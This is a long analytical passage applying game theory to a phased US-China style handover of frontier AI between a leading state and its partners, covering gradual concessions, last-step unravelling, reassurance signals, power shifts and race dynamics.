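In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. If the game repeats, each party must weigh the 5 points it could get now by defecting against what it would lose later. Its choice depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, 3 points in the next round count as 2.7 today. A 90% chance that there will be a next round has the same effect, so δ can stand for impatience, the risk of a breakdown, or both.

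Suppose each side threatens to defect forever after a single betrayal. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A betrayal brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, punishes less, so it requires more patience. A side that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Defecting has no advantage if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. But if δ is above 2/3, the victim of a lapse would rather not carry out the threat to retaliate. Retaliation leads two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting, which gives the victim 5 and 0 alternately, while overlooking the lapse gives the victim 3 every time.

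Even with a high δ, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two sides that expect each other to defect in every round have no reason to change, however patient they are, unless something like Osgood's announced first move gets cooperation started.

The prisoner's dilemma can be repeated indefinitely with the same stakes, but a Leader has a limited amount to hand over, so each step leaves less to gain from further cooperation.

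### A worked exchange

Suppose the Leader's whole share is worth 100 to the Partners, and the Leader loses 60 by giving it. What the Partners promise in return, such as limits on their own AI projects, is worth 100 to the Leader, and the Partners lose 60 by providing it. A completed exchange leaves each side 40 better off. But if the Leader delivers everything at once, the Partners already have their 100 and would only lose 60 by keeping their promise, so a Leader that foresees this doesn't deliver.

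The exchange can instead be split into 20 equal steps, in each of which both sides deliver something worth 5 to the other at a cost of 3 to themselves. The Leader goes first in each step and stops for good if the Partners fail to respond. After the Leader's tenth delivery, the Partners could save 3 by not responding, but they would lose ten more steps with a net gain of 2 each. After the nineteenth delivery only one such step remains, and after the twentieth there are none. The Partners' best plan is to respond 19 times and withhold their last delivery, which leaves them with 43 instead of 40, and the Leader with 35.

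This is the last-step problem. A Leader that expects no response to its twentieth delivery won't make it. The nineteenth step then becomes the last, so the Partners have no reason to respond to that one either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step. Strictly rational parties would never begin, even though the final temptation is only 3 points.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004) point out in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* that a finite series of steps need not unravel if each side will make small concessions for nothing, such as hammering in the last nail for free. Small steps have an advantage here, since a government that would never give away 60 out of goodwill might give away 3.

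It also helps if nobody knows which step will be the last. If there is always at least a 60% chance that another equal step will follow, the Partners expect to lose at least as much by stopping as they save. But equal steps can't continue indefinitely when the total is fixed, so a series without a last step must have shrinking steps.

Let each step be a fraction *q* of the one before. If a side loses 60 by responding to the current step, the later steps bring it net gains of 40*q*, 40*q*², 40*q*³ and so on, which add up to 40*q*/(1 − *q*). That sum is at least 60 when *q* is at least 0.6, so neither side gains by cheating at any step, provided that neither discounts the future. The table shows the first five steps with *q* at 0.6.

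| Step | Worth to the receiver | Cost to the giver | Each side's net gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

At this value, the saving from stopping equals the loss. Five steps deliver 92% of the total and ten deliver more than 99%. In a more gradual series with *q* at 0.8, stopping at the first step saves 12 and loses 32, which is a comfortable margin, but it takes 11 steps to deliver 90%.

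Impatience makes the condition stricter, because *q* multiplied by δ must then be at least 0.6. If δ is 0.9, *q* must be at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.6 or less, no shrinking series works.

### Why the steps shrink

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) proved that a pattern of this kind is unavoidable when neither side can take back what it has given. In an ordinary repeated game, a victim can punish a cheat by going back to open hostility. When concessions are irreversible, the victim can only refuse to make more, so every step depends on the promise of further steps. Cooperation therefore has to keep rising without reaching its final level. If costs and benefits are constant, each step in the most efficient series equals the previous step multiplied by the ratio of cost to benefit, divided by δ. In the example, this factor is about 0.6 when δ is close to 1. Lockwood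 and Thomas say Schelling may have been the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradual steps.

The result is less encouraging if each further concession requires a greater sacrifice than the last. In one of their examples, with a δ of 0.8, the first step covers 40% of the ideal level of cooperation, and later steps bring the total toward 80% but never past it. Close to the ideal level, the two sides together gain almost nothing from another step, while each still avoids a large sacrifice by withholding it. An AI Leader could well face this problem, since it will probably share its older methods first and its most valuable ones last.

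Lockwood and Thomas also found that a little reversibility helps. A side that can withdraw part of what it has given has more to gain from cheating, but it can also punish cheating more severely, and the harsher punishment matters more. Metered access to a model is therefore useful even though it transfers nothing permanently, because the Partners would lose it if they cheated.

The two sides in Lockwood and Thomas's model are alike, whereas the Leader and the Partners would trade different kinds of things. Pitchford and Snyder study an unequal pair, in which a seller invests in stages and a buyer, who could enjoy the benefit without paying, pays after each stage. The investments again have to shrink from one stage to the next. In their numerical example, with a 10% risk of breakdown after every stage, the first investment is 20% of the ideal amount and the total approaches 81%. The parties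 obtain 90% of the possible gain on average, so the method can work well even when they are unequal.

But the method fails if each step requires an inspection or a round of talks that costs the same however small the step is. The later steps eventually stop being worth taking, so the series has a last step and unravels like the 20 equal ones. Suppose checking costs each side 1 point per step in the series with *q* at 0.6. The net gain before that cost starts at 16 and falls below 1 at the seventh step, so both sides can see from the beginning that the sixth will be the last. Ending with many tiny concessions, each with its own inspection, would therefore be hard to justify.

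Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, found another reason for moving gradually. In their bargaining game, either party can walk out at any time, and every concession improves what the other party would get by walking out. This forces concessions to be gradual, although a completed agreement would leave the two parties better off in total. Compte and Jehiel note that the same reasoning applies to joint contributions when a party can go ahead with a partial project using what the others have put in so far. For example, partners that have learned half of the Leader's training methods might decide that is enough to work with.

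### An indivisible last item

Model weights are too hard to divide to be traded in a series of shrinking steps. Suppose the two sides trade the first 60% of the total value in small steps and each keeps one indivisible item for the end: the Leader must hand over its weights, and the Partners must permanently close their own frontier projects. Each item is worth 40 to the side that receives it and 24 to the side that gives it up. Once the Partners have the weights, they are better off by 24 if they keep their projects open, and the Leader has nothing left to withhold. If the Partners close their projects first, the Leader gains by keeping its weights.

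Lockwood and Thomas describe a case in which the benefit jumps when cooperation reaches its full level, as it would when a working copy of the weights arrives. The parties never reach that level, however patient they are. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, each gets an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation.

The last exchange could hold if the two sides cooperate further afterwards and either can still end that cooperation. In the example, the later cooperation must be worth at least 24 points to the side that could cheat. If it brings a net gain of 2 points a year, it reaches that total in 12 years, assuming no discounting. If each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, all the future years together are worth only 18 points, and the yearly gain would have to be about 2.7 to reach 24. New models to replace the ageing copy, supplies of chips, and joint work on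 safety might provide this gain. Since the Leader could withdraw any of these, it should keep some reversible concessions going after the irreversible one instead of using them all up beforehand.

An escrow might serve part of the same purpose. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), by the economists Anat Admati and Motty Perry, studies players who take turns contributing to a joint project. They may leave a worthwhile project unfinished if they can't recover what they put in, but the outcome is efficient if they only pledge contributions and pay once the pledges cover the whole cost. In a handover, a third party could hold the encrypted weights and release them when inspectors confirm that the Partners have closed their projects. But the Partners could reopen those projects later, so the Leader would still want them to have something to lose.

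The parties could also trade the large item first. The opening step in the table is worth 40, as much as the weights in this example, and the rest of the exchange would follow to keep both sides honest. But each side would then make its largest transfer at the start, when it knows least about the other.

### What a small step proves

The calculations so far assume that each side knows what the other wants. In a handover, the Partners would not know what the Leader wants, and the Leader might be just as unsure about them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of reassurance for this situation in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book. In this theory, a trustworthy side has the preferences of the assurance game, and an untrustworthy side has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they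 are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

This leads to an objection to very small steps, which is that an untrustworthy side might take them too. A concession is evidence of good faith only to the extent that an untrustworthy side would be less likely to make it than a trustworthy one. Suppose the Partners think there is a 10% chance that the Leader is trustworthy. If every trustworthy Leader would take a certain step and half of untrustworthy Leaders would refuse, seeing the Leader take it raises the estimate to 18%. If every untrustworthy Leader would take it too, the estimate stays at 10%, even after a hundred such steps.

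Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model with numerical payoffs. The two sides play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each, and the stakes in the first round are a fraction, α, of those in the second. At full stakes, a trustworthy side gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator. An untrustworthy side gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting against a cooperator. Either type gets 0 if both sides defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other side defects.

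These payoffs determine when the first round separates trustworthy sides from untrustworthy ones. Let *t* be the chance that the other side is trustworthy. An untrustworthy side that cheats at once can expect 2α*t*. If it cooperates first and cheats later, it gets α from a trustworthy partner, loses α to an untrustworthy one, and can take 2 from the trustworthy partner in the second round, for an expected total of α*t* − α(1 − *t*) + 2*t*. It prefers to cheat at once when α is at least 2*t*. By a similar calculation, if *t* is below one half, a trustworthy side will risk cooperating as long as α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

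| Initial trust | Smallest first step that exposes a cheat | Largest first step a trustworthy side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% of the later stakes | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 150% |

In Kydd's model, at every level of trust there is some first step that is safe enough for a peaceful state to take but risky enough that a hostile one would not. This is Kydd's answer to the offensive realists, international-relations theorists who hold that states must always assume the worst of one another. Yoder and Haynes explain that these realists see a "Goldilocks problem", in which a conciliatory gesture is either too dangerous for a peaceful state to make or so safe that a hostile one would make it as well.

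The range can be very narrow, however. With trust at 5%, the first step must be worth between 10% and 11% of what comes later, and governments can't measure trust or stakes that precisely. A typical opening step in GRIT, such as a month's access to an old model, would probably be worth far less than a tenth of a full handover. It would be safe, but a Leader that planned to renege would be just as willing to take it.

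Kydd objects only to small steps that don't tempt a cheat. A second paper from the same year, *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000), formalizes the intuition that trust has to begin with small cooperative gestures, and shows that such gestures can overcome mistrust in a social dilemma with many players. Small steps can build trust, but they must be large enough that a cheat would gain something by defecting right away.

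### Steps that grow

Osgood's plan addresses this by making the steps larger as the other side reciprocates. Eventually, a step should be large enough that an untrustworthy side reveals itself.

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) gives this some formal support. It models a partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is good or bad, and the two jointly set the stakes over time. In the best outcomes, they start small and let the stakes grow. The good and bad types separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, rules out plans that the partners would want to renegotiate along the way, and the types then separate less quickly. Quick separation therefore seems to depend on a schedule that the partners can stick to, but GRIT deliberately leaves the next step open.

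Growth also gives a cheat a reason to wait. The step discussed earlier costs 3 and is worth 5. Partners who intend to cheat eventually will still respond to it if they think a next step of the same size is at least 60% likely to arrive, because they can then keep a delivery worth 5 without responding. If the next step will be twice as large, a 30% chance is enough. Their confidence that it will arrive should also rise as the exchange goes well. In a series that grows smoothly, a patient cheat may therefore cooperate until the largest step, and the other side would discover its intentions only when the loss is greatest. The indivisible items in the earlier example make this more likely. Everything before them costs each side 36, and a cheat that expects to collect a final item worth 40 would accept that cost even if it received nothing else along the way.

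Growing steps therefore answer the objection only if one of them would make a cheat lose more than it can hope to gain by waiting. Such a step may hurt an honest state too. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) distinguishes signals that sink costs, which every sender bears, from signals that tie hands, which hurt only a sender that later breaks its word. The best-known ways for a state to show peaceful intentions involve substantial sunk costs. For example, a country that cuts its forces to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against every other. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight.

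A Leader that publishes its training methods incurs a sunk cost of this sort, because hostile third parties can read them too. Giving the Partners a working kill switch is closer to tying its hands, because an honest Leader doesn't expect them to use it. The Leader does still risk their misusing it. A Leader's willingness to install such a switch while it could still refuse is fairly good evidence of its intentions.

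The way each side responds also affects how much it learns about the other's intentions. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of good intentions. Even a long record of good behaviour under tit-for-tat may therefore be very weak evidence. Osgood's rule of carrying on for a while without a response does somewhat better, because a state that will receive the next small concession anyway has less reason to fake a friendly reply, so its reply is better evidence. But GRIT rewards a reply with larger steps, so some incentive to fake one remains.

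When each side doubts the other's motives, steps should start small and grow, but the last-step problem calls for steps that shrink as less remains to be exchanged. A handover has both problems, so its largest steps belong somewhere in the middle, after each side has had a chance to expose a cheat and while both still have a lot to gain. Larger steps can come later if collateral builds up. Pitchford and Snyder mention a model of venture capital by the economist Darwin Neher, in which the instalments eventually grow because the investor gains collateral as the project goes on. Partners that acquire data centres on their own soil, or part of the key to the encrypted weights, would hold similar collateral. Without it, or valuable cooperation afterwards, a plan that leaves the weights until last makes cheating most tempting when the threat of ending the exchange is weakest.

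## Game theory when the leader's advantage is growing

In the exchanges above, the reward for cheating depended on how much remained to be traded. In a real handover it would also depend on the date, because the Leader's models keep improving while the schedule runs. A Leader that breaks off in the second year keeps a better system than one that breaks off in the second month. The Partners can foresee this before the first step, so a schedule can fail because of what the Leader will be able to do near its end, even if both sides want to finish.

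### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

International-relations theorists met the same problem when they tried to explain war. Because war is destructive, two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why they might fail to find one. One reason is that a state growing stronger cannot commit to not using its new strength, so a rival that expects to be unable to resist it later may prefer to fight now.

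Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one condition behind several versions of this problem. In the model, two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can stop bargaining and use force to lock in a share, although this destroys part of the benefits. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the present value of everything there is to divide, M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining sides could each lock in at time t, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side of the inequality measures how much the rising side's guaranteed payoff grows in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides gain together by not fighting. An agreement fails when power shifts so fast that the rising side's guaranteed payoff grows by more than the surplus in a single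 period.

In a handover, the Leader is the rising side. It can lock in a share by breaking off the handover and using its lead. The Partners can lock in theirs by sabotaging its data centres, cutting off its chips or starting an all-out programme of their own. Suppose there is 100 to divide and each side could lock in 40 today, which leaves a surplus of 20 if they agree. If the Leader could lock in 55 next year (in today's terms), it can credibly promise the Partners up to 45, which is more than the 40 they would get by acting now. If it could lock in 70 next year, it can credibly promise them at most 30, which is less than 40, so they act now. The Leader might sincerely offer them 45, but a year later it would have no reason to settle for 55 when it could take 70.

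Powell's condition concerns the shift per period, so the same total shift does less harm if it is spread over more periods. The amount a breakdown would destroy also matters. In Fearon's model of preventive war, as Powell restates it, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once, by an amount Δ, and a war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. The shift must therefore exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, but only about 11 points if it would destroy a tenth.

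Agreements therefore survive larger shifts in power when a breakdown would be very destructive. This supports Plan A's vulnerable data centres, which make a renewed race damaging to both countries. It is also a reason to worry about cyberattacks. If the Partners could quietly cripple the Leader's project with little damage to anyone else, they would need less provocation to try.

### Gradual transfers and sudden jumps

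The Leader grows stronger through its own progress, but each step of a phased transfer strengthens the Partners. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied concessions that strengthen the side receiving them. In the model, two states divide territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so giving up land now makes later demands harder to resist.

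Fearon proved that, even on these terms, war does not occur if the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, neither is risk-seeking, and a small transfer changes the military odds only slightly. The side with the advantage takes one small piece after another, and the other side concedes each because it is too small to be worth a war.

Each concession can be very small. Suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that a war would harm the conceding state as much as losing the use of all the land for one round, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. The conceding state then gives up 1% of the territory per round. If land had no effect on military power, it would concede 10% at once. The process is even slower when states are patient, because they give more weight to the later losses that each concession causes.

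Bargaining can avoid a breakdown and still produce an unfair result. In Fearon's model, when a small advantage in resources brings a large advantage in war, the stronger state keeps demanding small concessions until the weaker one has little or nothing left. When extra resources matter less, the concessions lead to a stable balance. If a small lead in AI brings a large lead in power, gradual bargaining could result in the Partners conceding a little more to the Leader each month, instead of the Leader conceding to them as planned.

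Fearon's peaceful result can also fail if a single concession shifts power suddenly. A mountain pass or river crossing may give whoever holds it a military advantage, and a state may prefer war to giving it up because it knows further demands would follow. Sufficiently patient states may also fight if the object can't be divided indefinitely, however small the smallest possible slice is.

Powell showed that a small jump need not cause a war. In Fearon's version any jump can cause a war, but only because the losses from fighting become negligible for very patient states. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, a jump can cause a war only if it exceeds the same threshold as before. That threshold is 25 points when war would destroy a fifth of the benefits.

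Extra computing time or one more training method is a small step. A working copy of the Leader's newest model is closer to a single large step, and a copy of an older model lies somewhere between. A breakthrough inside the Leader's project could also cause a sudden jump in its advantage. No timetable can divide that jump into stages, so even a carefully graduated series of concessions could fail if a breakthrough came between two of them.

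The two sources of change work in opposite directions, so the parties can use one to offset the other. Powell's condition depends on the net shift, which they can reduce by strengthening the Partners or slowing the Leader down.

### A time budget

A simple example with invented figures shows how quickly the handover has to happen. Completed sharing is worth 100 to the Leader. Breaking off today and going alone is worth 50, but that value doubles every six months, so it matches completed sharing after six months. The value of going alone already allows for the Partners' response, such as withholding chips and restarting their own projects.

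After six months, going alone is worth as much to the Leader as sharing, so the Leader no longer has an incentive to keep its promise. Twelve two-week steps fit within that time. At the last step, in week 24, going alone is worth about 95, still less than sharing, so the Leader prefers to finish. A two-year schedule is too long, because going alone would be worth 800 by the end. Partners that can calculate this will give nothing in exchange for anything due after the sixth month.

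A better offer adds little time. If the Partners doubled the value of completed sharing to 200, the limit would move by one doubling period, from six months to twelve. To make the two-year schedule credible, they would have to raise the value to more than 800. Starting early can help as much as doubling the offer, since the limit is also twelve months if going alone is worth only 25 to the Leader at the outset. The limit also moves to twelve months if the value of sharing doubles every year, because only the difference between the two growth rates matters.

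The example assumes that the Leader needs the Partners' supplies or restraint to keep improving at this rate. If the Leader could reach 800 in two years without them, it would have little reason to begin.

The other way to gain time is to choose steps that make going alone less attractive. At a six-month doubling time, the value of going alone grows by about 12% a month. If each monthly step cuts that value by 5%, spread evenly over the month, the value grows by less than 7% a month and takes about 10.8 months to reach 100. A cut of about 11% a month cancels the growth and removes the time limit. The table gives the limit in months for other rates.

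| Doubling time of going alone | No cut | 5% cut a month | 8% cut | 10% cut | Monthly cut that removes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 21% |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 68 | 11% |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 107 | none | none | 6% |

Small differences matter a great deal near the last column. At a six-month doubling time, raising the cut from 8% to 10% adds almost four years. But a schedule designed for six-month doubling provides less than half a year if the doubling time falls to three months.

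The steps must erode the Leader's advantage about as fast as it grows. Many of the easiest opening steps would barely erode it. Incident reports and metered access to an old model may build some trust, but a Leader that has provided them for six months is just as able to proceed alone as before. Disclosing recent training methods, placing chips abroad, installing a working kill switch or accepting a cap on training runs would each make a real difference.

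Verification also takes time. Plan A allows one or two years to prepare monitoring equipment, which is longer than all the time available in the basic example. Parties with only six months would have to begin with inspectors and cameras.

### Why a Leader might agree

A Leader that accepts such steps gives up an option that would otherwise have become very valuable. It might do so because it can't get the 100 unless the Partners believe its promise, and in the example 100 is twice what it could initially get alone. The Partners should ask for any restrictions at the beginning, because this incentive shrinks quickly. After five months, going alone is worth 89, so the Leader gains only 11 by completing the exchange and has little reason to accept a new restriction.

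*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines another motive for a leader to share technology, which is to keep a laggard out of a dangerous race. In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI knowledge, which benefits its holder immediately, and more so if the other state lacks it. In each period, a state can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner in every later period and harms the loser. Neither state knows beforehand which discovery that will be.

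Under the pact in this model, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the pact, cooperation ends for good. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, a laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing, so the pact holds only when the gap is exactly two. This happens when the breakthrough matters a lot and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race because the laggard either drops out or accepts a deal, but if they are worth too much, no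 gap prevents one.

Perhaps unexpectedly, higher stakes make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the leader would not share at any gap. The leader shares to avoid losing, so a smaller penalty gives it less reason to share.

In a variant of the model, the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing technology. Payments don't stop the gap from widening, and a leader that gets far enough ahead may stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, so the leader stops paying earlier still, and the arrangement can unravel as in the last-step problem. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away. In other cases payments do work, including some where sharing technology does not. Where sharing works better, it is because the laggard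 can always resume the race.

Stafford and Trager found conditions under which the pact survives without perfect inspection, either when the laggard can research in secret or when it cannot see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, the leader hands over one discovery at regular intervals. The pact can then end if the leader goes too long without a discovery, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has nothing new to share or is holding back.

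The pact has a serious limitation as a model of a handover, because the leader never shares the final breakthrough and the laggard accepts second place permanently. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject a pacing agreement on such terms, and argues that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The pact only keeps the gap from growing, which is easier than closing it, as a phased transfer eventually must.

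Even so, the pact offers a better way to set the timetable than a monthly schedule. The Leader would release one older discovery for each new one it makes, so releases would speed up when its research did. Counting discoveries would be hard, but Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead release all its research up to a certain date. In a handover, the Leader might begin by releasing everything more than a year old and then shorten the delay in stages.

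A laggard too far behind to get a deal has reason to race until it is close enough. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that states might speed up their AI programmes if they expect generous rewards for slowing down. The negotiations could then cause some of the danger they were meant to avoid.

### When winning the race is dangerous

The Leader's interest in going alone also depends on whether it would survive winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, the two assumptions that make racing attractive. But a government that knows this may attack its rival before the rival finishes. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own country's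 constitution. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Their illustrative payoffs, chosen to fit that definition, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so verification can be far from perfect.

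But a payoff of 2 for racing alone is a strong assumption, and it is the payoff a growing lead would change. The next table changes only that payoff.

| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

If this payoff doubled every six months, the Leader would need only slightly more confidence after half a year, but three times as much after a year. A little under two months later, no assurance would be enough, because the game would have become a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the Leader. Inspections that had worked for a year could suddenly stop mattering, even though nobody had cheated and the equipment still worked.

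Katzke and Futerman would answer that racing alone stays unattractive because the dangers grow with the technology. This is plausible if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A government that trusted its engineers might disagree, and Katzke and Futerman describe such a case. Suppose the United States gives itself a 90% chance of controlling the system it is about to build, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States refrains. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead and accept the 10% risk. An agreement could change its mind by cutting the 20% chance to below 10%.

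They also doubt that commitment devices can help much, because no realistic penalty can outweigh a state's survival. They rely instead on verification, which shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise considers restraint rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained, but wants an agreement with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries.

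*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows how the payoffs and the odds of winning determine which game two countries are playing. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

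Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the left side is 16. If c, the harm from the extra danger, is 10, both countries race, even though both would prefer that neither did. If c is 20, mutual restraint becomes stable, but so is mutual racing, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

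Abraham and colleagues then let the game continue for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. The countries earn points from ordinary AI while they wait. In the simplest version, where each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint can hold even if the danger takes away only 10 points, provided that ordinary AI yields more at the normal pace. If it yields 1 point more per round, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one in seven. If the chance is higher, AGI is expected too soon for the earnings from ordinary AI to keep restraint stable.

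These games have no Leader, because the two countries are identical and agree about every risk and reward. The chance of AGI also stays the same from round to round, and Abraham and colleagues leave the case where it changes to future work. In a real race, both countries would probably expect the chance to rise. An agreement that was stable at a 5% chance per round would then have a foreseeable end, much like the six-month limit in the time budget.

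### Close to a decisive advantage

The time budget assumes smooth growth, but *Sharing the AI Windfall* addresses a more abrupt change when it warns that ordinary credibility tools may fail late in AI development. A country close to a decisive advantage may expect to break its word with few consequences, and a monthly cut of 11% would not offset a sudden tenfold increase in the payoff. Justen recommends that the United States use the coming years to make and keep commitments about sharing AI's benefits. Doing so would help with early bargains, but a good record matters least near the end of a handover.

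The leader's advantage may never become so decisive, Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs across the border.

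On this account, a huge economic lead does not make it safe to invade a nuclear state. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. China's would similarly protect it against an American Leader.

This addresses the fear of conquest better than the fear of a broken promise. Fearon also observes that American superiority has given Washington no noticeable power to make North Korea change its behaviour. Nuclear weapons would likewise protect a Leader that reneged. Its nuclear-armed Partners would survive the betrayal, but they could not easily force it to hand over what it owed, and Partners without nuclear weapons would have even less protection.

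Beliefs matter here as much as capabilities. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike isn't technically feasible. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. A slow handover could prolong that uncertainty unless its early steps let the Partners see what the Leader has. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, thinks the danger is speed itself, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Early inspection would partly address both concerns.

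If the advantage turns out to be decisive, the remaining safeguard is to have limited the Leader's options beforehand, with split keys or enforceable brakes that it cannot remove alone. Fearon's argument and a good diplomatic record are not substitutes for these limits.

### Current leads and the pace of research

By recent estimates, the lead is short compared with most treaty schedules. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking ability. Both compare released models, so a Leader's best unreleased model could be further ahead.

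A lead of three to seven months means that a follower needs that long to reach today's frontier. The time budget, which is how long the Leader will go on preferring to share, may be longer or shorter. A short lead is encouraging in one respect, since going alone is worth less when a rival is close behind. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the rival can also be too close, because it still hopes to win.

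The value of a month's lead depends on how much progress happens in a month, and that amount has been rising. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's records of how well its base models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

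Neither figure measures the value of going alone, which need not change sevenfold just because one of the figures does. But they make a constant doubling time look optimistic. If the doubling time fell from six months to three, the budget would shrink to six two-week steps, and the monthly cut needed to remove the limit would rise from 11% to 21%.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities, though computing power perhaps remained the most important resource for research. If so, the Leader's training methods are a large part of its advantage, and giving Partners access to finished models would leave most of that advantage intact. Disclosing the methods would reduce the lead fastest, but disclosure is irreversible. To keep up with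 its growing advantage, the Leader would have to start disclosing them within weeks, before it had learned much about its Partners.

Pacing could relieve some of this pressure. If the two sides first agreed to slow frontier training, as some AI companies have briefly done on their own, the Leader would give up speed without revealing any secrets. Stretching the doubling time from six months to twelve would double the basic budget and nearly halve the monthly cut needed to remove the limit. The Partners would have to slow down too, or the Leader would be giving away its lead for nothing.

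## Laboratory experiments and computer tournaments

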